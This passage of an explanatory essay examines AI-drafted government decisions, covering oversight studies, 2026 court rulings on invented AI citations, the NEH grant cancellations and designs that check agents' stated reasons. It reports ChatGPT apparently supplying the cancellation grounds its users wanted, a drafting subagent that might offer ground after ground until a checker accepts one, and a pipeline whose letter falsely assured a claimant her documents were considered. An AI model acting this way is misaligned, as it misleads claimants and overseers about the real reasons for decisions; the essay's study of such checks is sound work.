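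Research on public decisions is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, in which people received a prediction about teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. This is evidence against the idea that officials are especially deferential to machines, but it does not show that they check either kind of advice well enough.

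The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight corrects a biased system. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice that a system favours men, because the bias shows only across many cases.

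The most encouraging evidence comes from caseworkers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports to investigate with help from a program that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the caseworkers were more likely to depart from the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

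These staff could compare the score with what the caller had reported and with the family's records. A reviewer who knows the case from another source can notice when a recommendation does not fit it, but one who sees only the recommendation can check only whether it is internally consistent. Ms K's draft passed that check because 1,850 is more than 1,800.

Authorities sometimes cite how often officials change a system's proposals as evidence of real oversight. That rate means little unless the authority also knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose officials changed 1% of proposals, and every change was correct. They caught every mistake if 1% of the proposals were wrong, but only one in five if 5% were wrong.

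### When courts found that AI had done the reasoning

Courts in several countries overturned decisions in 2026 after evidence emerged that AI had done some of the reasoning. The rulings have different legal grounds, and most have less to do with signatures than readers of the headlines would think.

The Quebec Superior Court quashed an arbitrator's award that cited articles and judgments that do not exist. The arbitrator had ruled on a dispute between an association of residential care providers and the public health service. As the legal scholar Paul Daly explains in Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, the invented sources were the only articles and judgments the arbitrator had relied on, and they were central to his analysis. The parties had chosen him to decide, and by relying on AI he had not done so himself.

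Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Daly reads it as allowing decision-makers to have help with drafting, provided they actually make the decision. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reads it more strictly, as confirming that decision-makers must write their own reasons and may not leave this to staff, lawyers or AI. If the stricter rule applied to benefit offices, Ms K's refusal would breach it, but so would many letters that junior staff draft for their managers. Daly's reading therefore fits ordinary administration better. Daly and Blake both report that the court left open whether AI errors in minor parts of a decision would matter.

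Courts normally protect the secrecy of a judge's or arbitrator's deliberations. Daly also thinks that if a decision shows signs of AI use, such as invented sources, a court may be justified in lifting that secrecy and requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used AI, including the prompts.

India's Supreme Court went further. A customs official had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on Vijay Gadiya for allegedly declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. In September 2026, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) recorded that the judges had checked the official's sources themselves. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and some real judgments did not support the points the official cited them for. The court set the penalty aside without considering whether Mr Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds, and sent the case to a different official of the same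 rank.

The court quoted its own earlier ruling that a judge's decision is no decision at all if "even an iota" of invented material enters into it, whether or not the material affected the outcome. This is much stricter than the approach in Quebec. The court still accepted AI as an aid, but said that "assistance can never be substituted for adjudication".

The Bombay High Court decided much less in its order of 30 October 2026 in favour of the company Quanta Logistics. A customs commissioner had ruled against Quanta in August, citing two Supreme Court judgments that Quanta could not find in any database. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that Quanta argued the commissioner had used AI without thinking independently. The court quashed the ruling with the customs department's consent and sent the case back. Contestability's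 *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* points out that the order does not record that the judges checked the citations or that the department admitted using AI. The order is therefore not a precedent on what an official must do before signing.

Other Indian cases show how little some officials read before they sign. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the Gujarat High Court quashed the cancellation of a business's tax registration in August. Thyagarajan's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the officer admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a tax notice whose annex still contained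 the AI's suggestions for improving the draft.

In all these cases, errors in the text revealed the problem. Anyone can look up a Supreme Court judgment, and Quanta only had to search for two of them. Ms K's refusal contains no invented source or figure, but a court cannot tell from the lack of obvious errors whether her official did any more thinking than the officer in Gujarat.

### The chairman's name on 1,400 letters

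The US case shows what a court can find when it examines how a signed decision was made. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Each letter ended with the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald.

McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, took over a review of the agency's grants. The agency's staff had already rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar topics. One of the two employees, Justin Fox, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that staff had rated as unrelated. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"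 and requested an answer under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Fox added the answers as "DEI rationales" to the lists of grants to cancel. Judge McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds to cancel grants, and had supplied those grounds.

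Mr McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some of them made no sense. He asked DOGE to spare the projects whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, while acknowledging that "it's your decision". The two men refused. DOGE staff wrote the letters, sent them from an outside email account and, as far as Mr McDonald knew, typed his signature. The letters did not contain the ChatGPT rationales. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda.

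Judge McMahon held that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had exercised decisive power over the grants without legal authority. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government from carrying out the cancellations. None of her three holdings is a general rule against using ChatGPT or a finding that the letters gave inadequate reasons.

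The holding on authority is the most relevant to sign-off. Under it, a chairman's name does not make a decision his when the evidence shows that other people took it. Mr McDonald noticed bad reasons but had no real power to act on them. A court would find it much easier to attribute the refusal in Ms K's case to the official who signed it, because that official had the power to act on bad reasons, despite not noticing them.

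The evidence came out only because the court intervened. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned AI. After the court ordered it to supplement the record and allowed the claimants to seek further evidence, it produced about 3,700 more, and the people involved testified under oath. As *Pintarich* showed in Australia, what an official was really thinking may emerge only from such testimony. Scholarly associations with thousands of members could afford a case like this, but a housing benefit claimant generally could not.

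### The case for signing other people's drafts

Defenders of sign-off can point out that officials have long adopted text they did not write. Civil servants draft ministers' letters, clerks draft judges' opinions, and a planning committee that follows its officers' advice normally adopts their reasoning too.

In *Cojocaru* (2013), a medical negligence case, the trial judge copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his reasons almost word for word from the claimants' written arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of the practice but would not set the judgment aside on that ground. Copying alone is not enough. A challenger must show that a reasonable observer would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently.

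Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a sensible way to get decisions of acceptable quality at a tolerable cost, especially when staff are overworked. Samaha also doubts that audits of officials' thoughtfulness would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove. Daly suggests in Administrative Law Matters that generative AI could help officials write reasons that are better justified and easier to understand than those they would write alone.

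Pasquale gives two replies to people who compare AI to a clerk. The first is that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text and cannot appreciate what a refusal would mean to someone. This difference may matter a great deal in an asylum case, but it seems less important for averaging three payslips. The second is that the comparison is irrelevant when the law requires the decision-maker to consider the material personally. This reply is stronger, but it covers only those cases.

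A clerk who drafts a refusal has normally read the file, whereas the subagent that drafted Ms K's refusal had never received her payslips. An official who trusts the clerk's draft is relying on someone who could have noticed the back pay and can answer questions about it. The judge in *Cojocaru* had heard the trial, so he also knew the case independently of the text he copied.

Adoption can therefore work even when a pipeline wrote the draft. Suppose the pipeline proposes refusing another claimant because his tenancy agreement has expired. The official opens the agreement, sees that it ended in January, checks that the scheme requires a current one, and signs. The expired agreement is then a genuine reason for the refusal, because the official relied on it when deciding. This holds even if the pipeline picked that reason only because earlier refusals often mentioned it.

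The mammogram experiment is a reason for some caution. If an official would have signed the opposite draft just as readily, agreement with this one is weak evidence of independent thought. But an official who opens the document has a chance to disagree with it and can answer questions about the reason later.

This kind of review takes time, so an authority that requires it will save less money than Nevada hoped to. How long it takes depends on the file. Ms K sent six documents, which an official could read in a few minutes, while a 75-page care application might take most of an hour.

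Ms K's official adopted only one reason, that 1,850 is more than 1,800. The signature could not make the decision letter adequate, because the draft did not address back pay and the official had not considered it. The signature also could not make the assurance about her employer's letter true. For that, the official would have had to read the employer's letter, and would then have found the back pay.

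## How could a pipeline be built so that its reasons hold up?

In Ms K's refusal letter, the comparison with the income limit constrained the outcome, but the assurance about her employer's letter did not. Developers have tried several ways to make the reasons in a letter constrain the decision. Most of them leave less of the work to the language model.

### Let a rule engine decide

In the best-established design, language models read the documents and a traditional rules-based program, called a rule engine, applies the law. People first translate the scheme into formal rules, sometimes with a model's help. For each claim, a model then fills in the facts that the rules require. The rule engine calculates the result and records which rules it used, and the authority writes the letter from that record.

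Ms K's income rule would be (*P* − *B*) / 3 ≤ 1,800, where *P* is her total pay over the three months and *B* is the part of it that is back pay for earlier work. If the extracting subagent enters 5,550 and 600, the engine gets 1,650, which is within the limit. If the subagent overlooks the back pay, the engine has no value for *B*, which the rule requires. But it can work out that she meets the limit only if *B* is at least 150, since 5,550 − 150 is three times 1,800. The authority could then ask Ms K whether at least 150 of her pay was for work done before January.

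Whether the reasons hold up depends largely on what the engine does when a fact is missing. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether police may share data. It cites the legal source of each rule that led to its conclusion. When it lacks information, it asks the user for the facts most likely to settle the question, and it refers contradictory results to an expert.

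*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, which decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. It marks each fact as observed in the patient's record, filled in under a stated policy, or unresolved. If Ms K's authority assumed that pay included no back pay unless the file showed otherwise, a letter from such a system would state that assumption, and she could answer it with her employer's letter. But if a programmer set *B* to zero without stating the assumption, the engine would repeat the original mistake even though its derivation contained no errors.

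VERDICT, using GPT-5-mini, agreed with the official judgments on 304 of 363 pairs of patients and trials, and it did better than models that decided alone. Its developers traced the 59 disagreements and found that 31 arose because VERDICT treated missing information differently from the people who made the judgments, 10 arose because a model mistranslated something into the formal language, and none came from the logic. The patients' records were synthetic, though, and a real benefits file would probably be messier.

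Results on tax cases are less encouraging. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models 100 invented cases and simplified sections of the US tax code. The models either calculated the tax themselves or wrote a program for a logic engine to run. An answer counted as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
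|---|---|---|---|
| o3 calculates | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 writes a program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 calculates | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 writes a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 calculates twice and the answers must match | 73 | 9 | 18 |

Writing a program reduced the number of wrong answers for both models, but GPT-5 did even better by calculating twice. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak argument for a rule engine. A better one is that the engine's record shows which rule produced the answer, whereas two matching calculations do not. The models in the table also had to translate the law from scratch for every case. They performed much better when they could use an expert translation of the statute and see how experts had translated similar cases.

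That translation takes a lot of work. According to *CUTECat* (2024), a program for French housing benefits ran to 19,655 lines in Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, compared with 776 for a calculation used in income tax. Someone also has to update such a program whenever the law changes.

Translating a statute into code also involves legal choices. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes rebuilding the French calculation, because the source code could not be obtained, and draws on conversations with the ministry officials who write the law. It identifies three types of small choice that had gone unnoticed. Ms K's scheme would require similar choices. If an employer pays a bonus in March for the previous year's work, a programmer has to decide whether it counts as back pay, and that decision will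 affect every claimant with a bonus. But officials can find the choice in the code, approve it and defend it.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, argue that the main benefit of the design is that it moves uncertainty from individual decisions to the written rules, where people can examine it. They tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law. When they asked it each of the other seven questions ten times, it was wrong every time. By April it was getting most of those seven right, although the supplier had announced no new version.

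Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine, and their engine's perfect score on these questions shows only that it follows its own rules. The unannounced change matters more to an authority than either score. An authority that tests a supplier's model in March may be deciding claims with a different one in April, while a rule engine applies the same rules until someone edits them.

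### Check the letter before it goes out

An authority can also leave its pipeline as it is and check each explanation against the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a checker for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the programme's regulations into formal rules, each linked to its source.
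2. The model translates the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary.
3. The system adds the outcome and the facts of the case.
4. A solver, which is a program that looks for contradictions, checks whether all of this can be true together. If it cannot, the solver lists a small set of rules involved in the conflict.

One explanation was that a man's income was above the limit for a household of one. In the record, his income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082, so the solver accepted the explanation as a justification for ending his benefits. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver rejected it and identified the income rule.

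They repeated this with 50 decisions from appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The checker distinguished original outcomes from reversed ones about 98% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying which rule was involved, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary rules.

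The test was fairly easy, since most readers would notice an approval justified by excessive income. The fault in Ms K's letter is subtler, because the outcome follows from the stated reason, but the reason rests on a wrong figure. If the checker took the 1,850 figure from the pipeline, it would pass her letter. To catch the mistake, it would need to extract the facts from her documents independently and have the back-pay exception in its rules. The authority would then pay for a second reading of every file, and both readings could miss the same remark.

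Even a perfect checker would establish only that the letter could justify the refusal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla similarly point out that a decision may still be right when the solver rejects its explanation. The authority therefore has to be careful about how it handles a rejected draft. If it asks the drafting subagent to try again, the subagent may offer one ground after another until the checker accepts one, whether or not that ground led to the refusal. If it sends the claim back to the income calculation instead, the check can change the outcome.

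### Put conditions on every step

Ms K's orchestrator was a language model that could leave out a remark without breaking any rule. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) replaces this kind of orchestrator with a controlling agent that works through a fixed checklist. An expert writes an ontology, which is a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field of work. A language model then helps turn it into roles for subagents and conditions that must always hold. Each subagent sees only its own part of the case and can only propose changes. The controlling agent, which sees everything, accepts a proposal if all the conditions would still hold, and otherwise rejects it or refers it to a person. It logs every decision and, when it rejects a proposal, the condition that failed.

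Sterling developed the design for billing rules in Arizona's public health insurance programme, which limits how many drug tests it will pay for. In one example, David has gone more than 90 days without a positive test, so he is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days. He has one on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and his clinic orders a second detailed test to confirm it. But the positive result has moved David into a group entitled to only one detailed test every seven days. A billing agent that still has his old status would approve the second test, but the controlling agent has his new status and rejects it.

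In Ms K's case, the authority could require that nobody propose an income figure until every remark about a payment has been either applied or rejected under a named rule. The controlling agent would then reject 1,850, and the log would record the remark about March as unresolved. That entry would give the actual reason the refusal was stopped, because the unmet requirement stopped it. The log of an accepted proposal is less informative, because it shows only that nothing on the checklist prevented the decision. The authority still has to explain why it made that decision.

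Sterling proves mathematically that the controlling agent never accepts a change that breaks a condition, however badly the subagents behave. The proof assumes that the software works as designed, and it does not cover conditions that misstate the law. Sterling supplies working code for two fields but does not measure how many mistakes the design prevents in practice. The design also would not have helped Ms K if nobody had set a condition about remarks, or if the extracting subagent had never reported hers.

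An authority could not rely on a language model that checks its own reasoning in the way it can rely on a fixed condition, because the model both finds the faults and determines when it has repaired them. Such a check would take less work, though, since nobody would have to write the conditions in advance, and it may well improve a draft decision. Yuan and colleagues have a model examine its own reasoning for faults such as missing assumptions and circular arguments, then repair the faulty steps until it finds no more. On one set of questions, this raised a small model's share of exactly correct answers to 43.7%, from 38.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

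### Change the fact and run the claim again

The designs described so far try to prevent false reasons. An authority can also test a reason after the pipeline gives it, much as Caputo proposes, by correcting the fact it cites and running the claim again. If the pipeline still refuses the claim, the reason was probably not the real one. The test constrains the outcome only if the authority does not issue refusals that fail it.

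Suppose a tester reduces Ms K's March pay from 2,250 to 2,050. Her average falls to 1,783, so the pipeline should now accept her income, and it probably would. The reason in her letter would then pass the test, but the test would not reveal that the original figure was wrong. To check the assurance about her employer's letter, the tester could replace the employer's letter with one that does not mention back pay. If the pipeline refuses her equally often with either letter, the employer's letter made no difference.

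Language models often fail this kind of test. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, which presents VERDICT, models that decide alone were also asked why a patient did not qualify for a trial. After the stated obstacles were edited out of the patient's record, the models reversed their decisions in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the method. Some of the failures were due to invalid edits, since a clinician who checked a sample found about 80% of them valid. In VERDICT, removing the conditions that the solver identifies always reverses the result, provided that the model has read the record correctly.

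Building the test into a system seems to help. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering and predicts which changes would reverse its decisions. Those predictions were right 58% of the time with checks of this kind, up from 41% without them. Many explanations still fail, and an authority would have to pass those cases to an official.

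The second run has to start without the first decision in the model's context. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that seeing the earlier decision may bias the model's answer. The tester also needs a control. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between films or people described in short profiles. When a model said it had rejected an option because the profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence to the profile supplying that fact. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

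In one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. A second group of three showed no clear difference. Rastogi also found that an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. A tester who changes Ms K's payslip should therefore also test an irrelevant change to it, such as a new payroll number, and compare the results. With 20 runs each for the original file, the corrected file and the control, testing one reason would take 60 runs, so the authority might have to limit such tests to a sample of refusals and to claims that people dispute.

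The test can also leave a refusal unchanged even though the reason was real, because a second ground, such as renting from a close relative, may still apply. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* examined seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when several independent grounds applied, correcting just one almost never changed the result. Under the public housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of facts that led to a refusal involved at least two grounds. These are possible combinations, not real applicants, but they show how easily the test could make a real reason look false. The tester has to remove the other grounds first and then change the one in question.

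A rule engine makes this easier because it can list every ground that applies. Language models given the rules can often do it too. When a refusal had several grounds, the five most capable models in the study wrote explanations that gave people a way to reverse it in 92% to 99% of cases, although the average fell to 84% when there were four or more grounds. A reviewer also has to ask whether acting on the explanation would work. The best of the other models tested as reviewers was very good at telling useful explanations from useless ones when given that question, but the models' answers hardly distinguished them when the question was whether the reasons were correct.

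### When the decision calls for judgement

Ms K's claim calls for an entitlement decision, in which the scheme fixes the answer once the authority has established the facts. Rule engines suit such decisions best, but establishing some of the facts may take judgement. Suppose her employer's letter were unsigned. The engine would need a yes or no on whether she had proved her back pay. If a language model entered "no", the engine would accurately report that she had failed to prove it, but the explanation for the "no" would be generated text, with the usual weaknesses. It would be better for the controlling agent to pause the claim until an official had read the letter and written down a finding.

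Open-textured terms, whose limits the law leaves to be worked out case by case, cause a similar problem. If the scheme covered only "suitable" homes, no formula would settle whether a damp flat with a broken lift was suitable for a tenant with asthma. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formal rules cannot fully capture discretion or open-textured standards.

In a discretionary decision, the law leaves the choice to the authority. For example, it may be allowed to make a hardship payment to a tenant who could lose her home, taking into account her savings, her health and her children. An engine could check that she is a tenant and that the payment is below a legal maximum. A controlling agent could halt the process until an official had recorded a view on each consideration. Neither could determine how much her health should count against her savings. The authority could turn the considerations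 into points, but a fixed score might stop it from considering her individual circumstances, and a rule like Germany's section 35a would bar it from automating the choice at all.

A tester can still change the cited facts here, but the standard for passing is different. If the authority refuses the payment because of her savings, removing them may not reverse the decision, because several considerations may have counted together. The tester would instead look for a change in how often the payment is refused. If refusals fell from 90 runs in 100 to 40, her savings clearly mattered, whereas a fall to 88 would be a reason to doubt the letter. The test cannot show whether the authority gave her savings a reasonable weight.

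In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) propose a way to make explicit how preferences are weighed when governments make regulations, though they don't address decisions on individual claims. Separate agents represent the preferences of different groups, and a published rule combines those preferences into a recommendation to a human regulator. They reject asking a single model for a recommendation, partly because nobody could tell whether its reasons had determined the recommendation or were "merely an after-the-fact attempt to support it."

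Their example is where to put several polluting power plants. Under a simple majority vote, all the plants would go to one neighbourhood, because people everywhere else would vote to put them there. If the rule gives more weight to those who would suffer most, the plants may be spread out. The choice of rule is a real reason for the recommendation, because a different rule could have produced a different result. The regulator may depart from the recommendation but might have to publish a justification.

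Hofweber and colleagues say that nobody has yet built such a system for regulation. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which agents with the profiles of different social groups discuss a policy. The system gives policymakers the rationale behind each position and reports disagreement as a finding. In both designs, the explanation is only as good as the agents' picture of the people they represent. An agent that misjudges what tenants want will distort the recommendation even if everyone can inspect the rule that combines the views.

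A design like this could help a ministry decide whether a housing benefit scheme should exclude back pay. It would not suit Ms K's claim, because the scheme has already settled that question and other people's preferences are not a lawful ground for refusing her. For the hardship payment, an authority could assign one agent to each consideration in the law and publish the weights. It would then have to defend those weights, and still let an official depart from them when they do not fit a tenant's circumstances.
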